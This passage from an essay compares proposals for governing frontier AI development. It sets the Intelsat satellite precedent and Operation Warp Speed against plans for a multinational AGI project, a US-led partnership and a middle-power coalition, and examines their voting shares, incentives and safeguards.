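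Some readers also objected to who would get rich. One had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and thought the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. One reply was that governments should not confiscate investments made under the existing rules, but could raise taxes on the largest gains, for instance by 10 percentage points on income above $1 trillion.

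### Comsat and Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States created a private company once before to develop a strategic technology, then shared control with its allies. In 1961 President Kennedy promised a worldwide communications satellite system, largely to win a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. The Defense Department wanted private ownership because it thought legislation for a public system would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership because it thought this would help with diplomacy, and the Justice Department feared a private monopoly.

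Congress compromised in 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Telecommunications carriers received half the shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six directors on the board, and the president appointed three more. The president's directors could see what the company was doing and argue against it, but the other twelve could outvote them. The government had more influence through its control of the only American rockets that could launch the satellites.

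In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries formed Intelsat to own the satellites. Members invested money, paid to use the system and shared the returns. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use. The United States started with about 60% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

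On fourteen kinds of important decisions, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and launches. On those decisions, the Europeans could delay the outcome but not block it if the other three countries voted with the United States.

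Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States had won its dominant position by promising to renegotiate later, and it kept that promise with new agreements that took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979.

### A multinational AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this system to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban frontier training outside the project unless the project permitted it. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build its models, and would own the results. Companies could buy shares in the project and receive profits, but only countries could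 vote.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders a combined 15%, and countries that followed the project's rules 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

The United States would need another 14.7% of the votes to reach two-thirds, which is almost everything the other founders hold. But the shares that companies buy carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States could have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the threshold alone. The only check on it would then be the founders' separate consent, which the draft treaty accompanying the proposal does not require.

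Forethought expects Washington to accept because it would keep a majority, share the cost, and secure the chips and chipmaking machines its allies supply. The allies could also threaten to withhold them. They would join because they might otherwise have no say over AGI. The companies would get access to much larger training runs than they could otherwise expect.

Half the project's computing power would be in data centers on American soil, which the United States could seize. To prevent this, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and encrypting the model weights so that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. This would work only if American engineers could not disable the switches first. The founders would also have to decide how many of them must act together to use the switches, because if one were enough, New Zealand alone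 could stop the entire project.

The Intelsat precedent is weakest as a guide to what companies would accept. In 1962 AT&T had plans for an international satellite system, whereas today's AI companies already have models, staff and paying customers. Forethought acknowledges that governments have been less involved in AI than they were in satellites, but expects this to change as AI becomes more expensive and more important to the military. That could explain why governments would want the project, but a company would still have to give up independent frontier training, which is the basis of its business.

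### Partnerships with and without Washington

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the American government would have the final say. The United States, its allies and leading companies would pay for a very large data center and train a frontier model there. The data center would probably be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Belfield thinks giving each country a vote could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, so allies and companies would instead receive information, give advice and have the right to withdraw.

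Belfield expects governments to join because the costs could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and no single country controls the whole chip supply chain. Companies would rather join a partnership that lets them profit than be nationalized. They would also face pressure to join, since chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to it. The cost argument has weakened since 2024, because the companies behind Stargate plan to spend on that scale without a government partner in the data centers.

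Giving Washington the final say would also concentrate power in one president. Belfield concedes that the partnership could reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, and calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. He also argues that the need to keep allies in the partnership would restrain the United States. But an ally that left would have to abandon machines it had helped pay for. Britain would have much less bargaining power than the Netherlands, which could still threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment.

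*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a stronger check for a project under direct government control, a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. An allied partnership could use the same kind of board, though the board's independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss its members.

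Other countries could also try to build frontier AI without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers pool their computers, researchers and data. Appointed managers would run the partnership under the members' oversight, and the founders would decide later who could license the models. The main attraction is protection against a foreign government cutting off access, as the United States did seven months after the paper appeared.

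Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership would still depend on American chips, and say that reducing this dependence would require separate investment in chipmaking. They also hope that better methods will let the partnership compete without matching American spending. But that spending is rising faster than they assumed. They projected that the hardware for a leading data center would cost $20.6 billion in 2028. The hardware at the Abilene data center has probably reached that cost already, if it makes up the usual two-thirds of the site's estimated $31 billion total.

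### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, paid companies to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines but left them in control of their products. In July 2020 the government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech for $1.95 billion. It would pay only if regulators authorized the vaccine and the companies delivered it. The government gave Moderna more help before it had a product, committing up to $955 million for development and about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses.

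The government owned the doses it bought, while the companies owned the vaccines and could sell them elsewhere. Regulators reviewed the trial results and could refuse authorization. Taxpayers bore part of the risk of failure. For example, the government committed up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, whose vaccine never received American authorization. Regulators authorized the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020, seven months after the program began.

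The economist Sebastien Laye called for a similar program in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The goal would be an automated researcher that could fit ten years of AI progress into one. The government would define this goal and test whether it had been met, fund some ambitious research, help coordinate computing power and protect the labs from foreign spies. Laye thinks this suits an administration that would not want to run the project itself. He also thinks the companies need help with security. He does not say whether the government would buy the resulting model or gain any rights over it.

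Without such a purchase, the comparison with Warp Speed leaves out the source of the government's bargaining power. In the first months, the federal government was the only American buyer of COVID-19 vaccines, and its orders assured companies of a market. AI companies already have many customers, and an order as large as the one Pfizer received would cover about 5% of the cost of a Stargate site with 1 GW of computing equipment. Laye does not answer this objection.

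A large advance order could still influence companies if it paid for something their other customers don't demand, such as protection against foreign intelligence services. The order would also need a clear test of success. Regulators could judge a vaccine by whether it prevented disease in a trial, but it is much harder to prove that an AI system has compressed ten years of research into one. Computing time, which the EU plans to buy from its gigafactories, is easier to specify.
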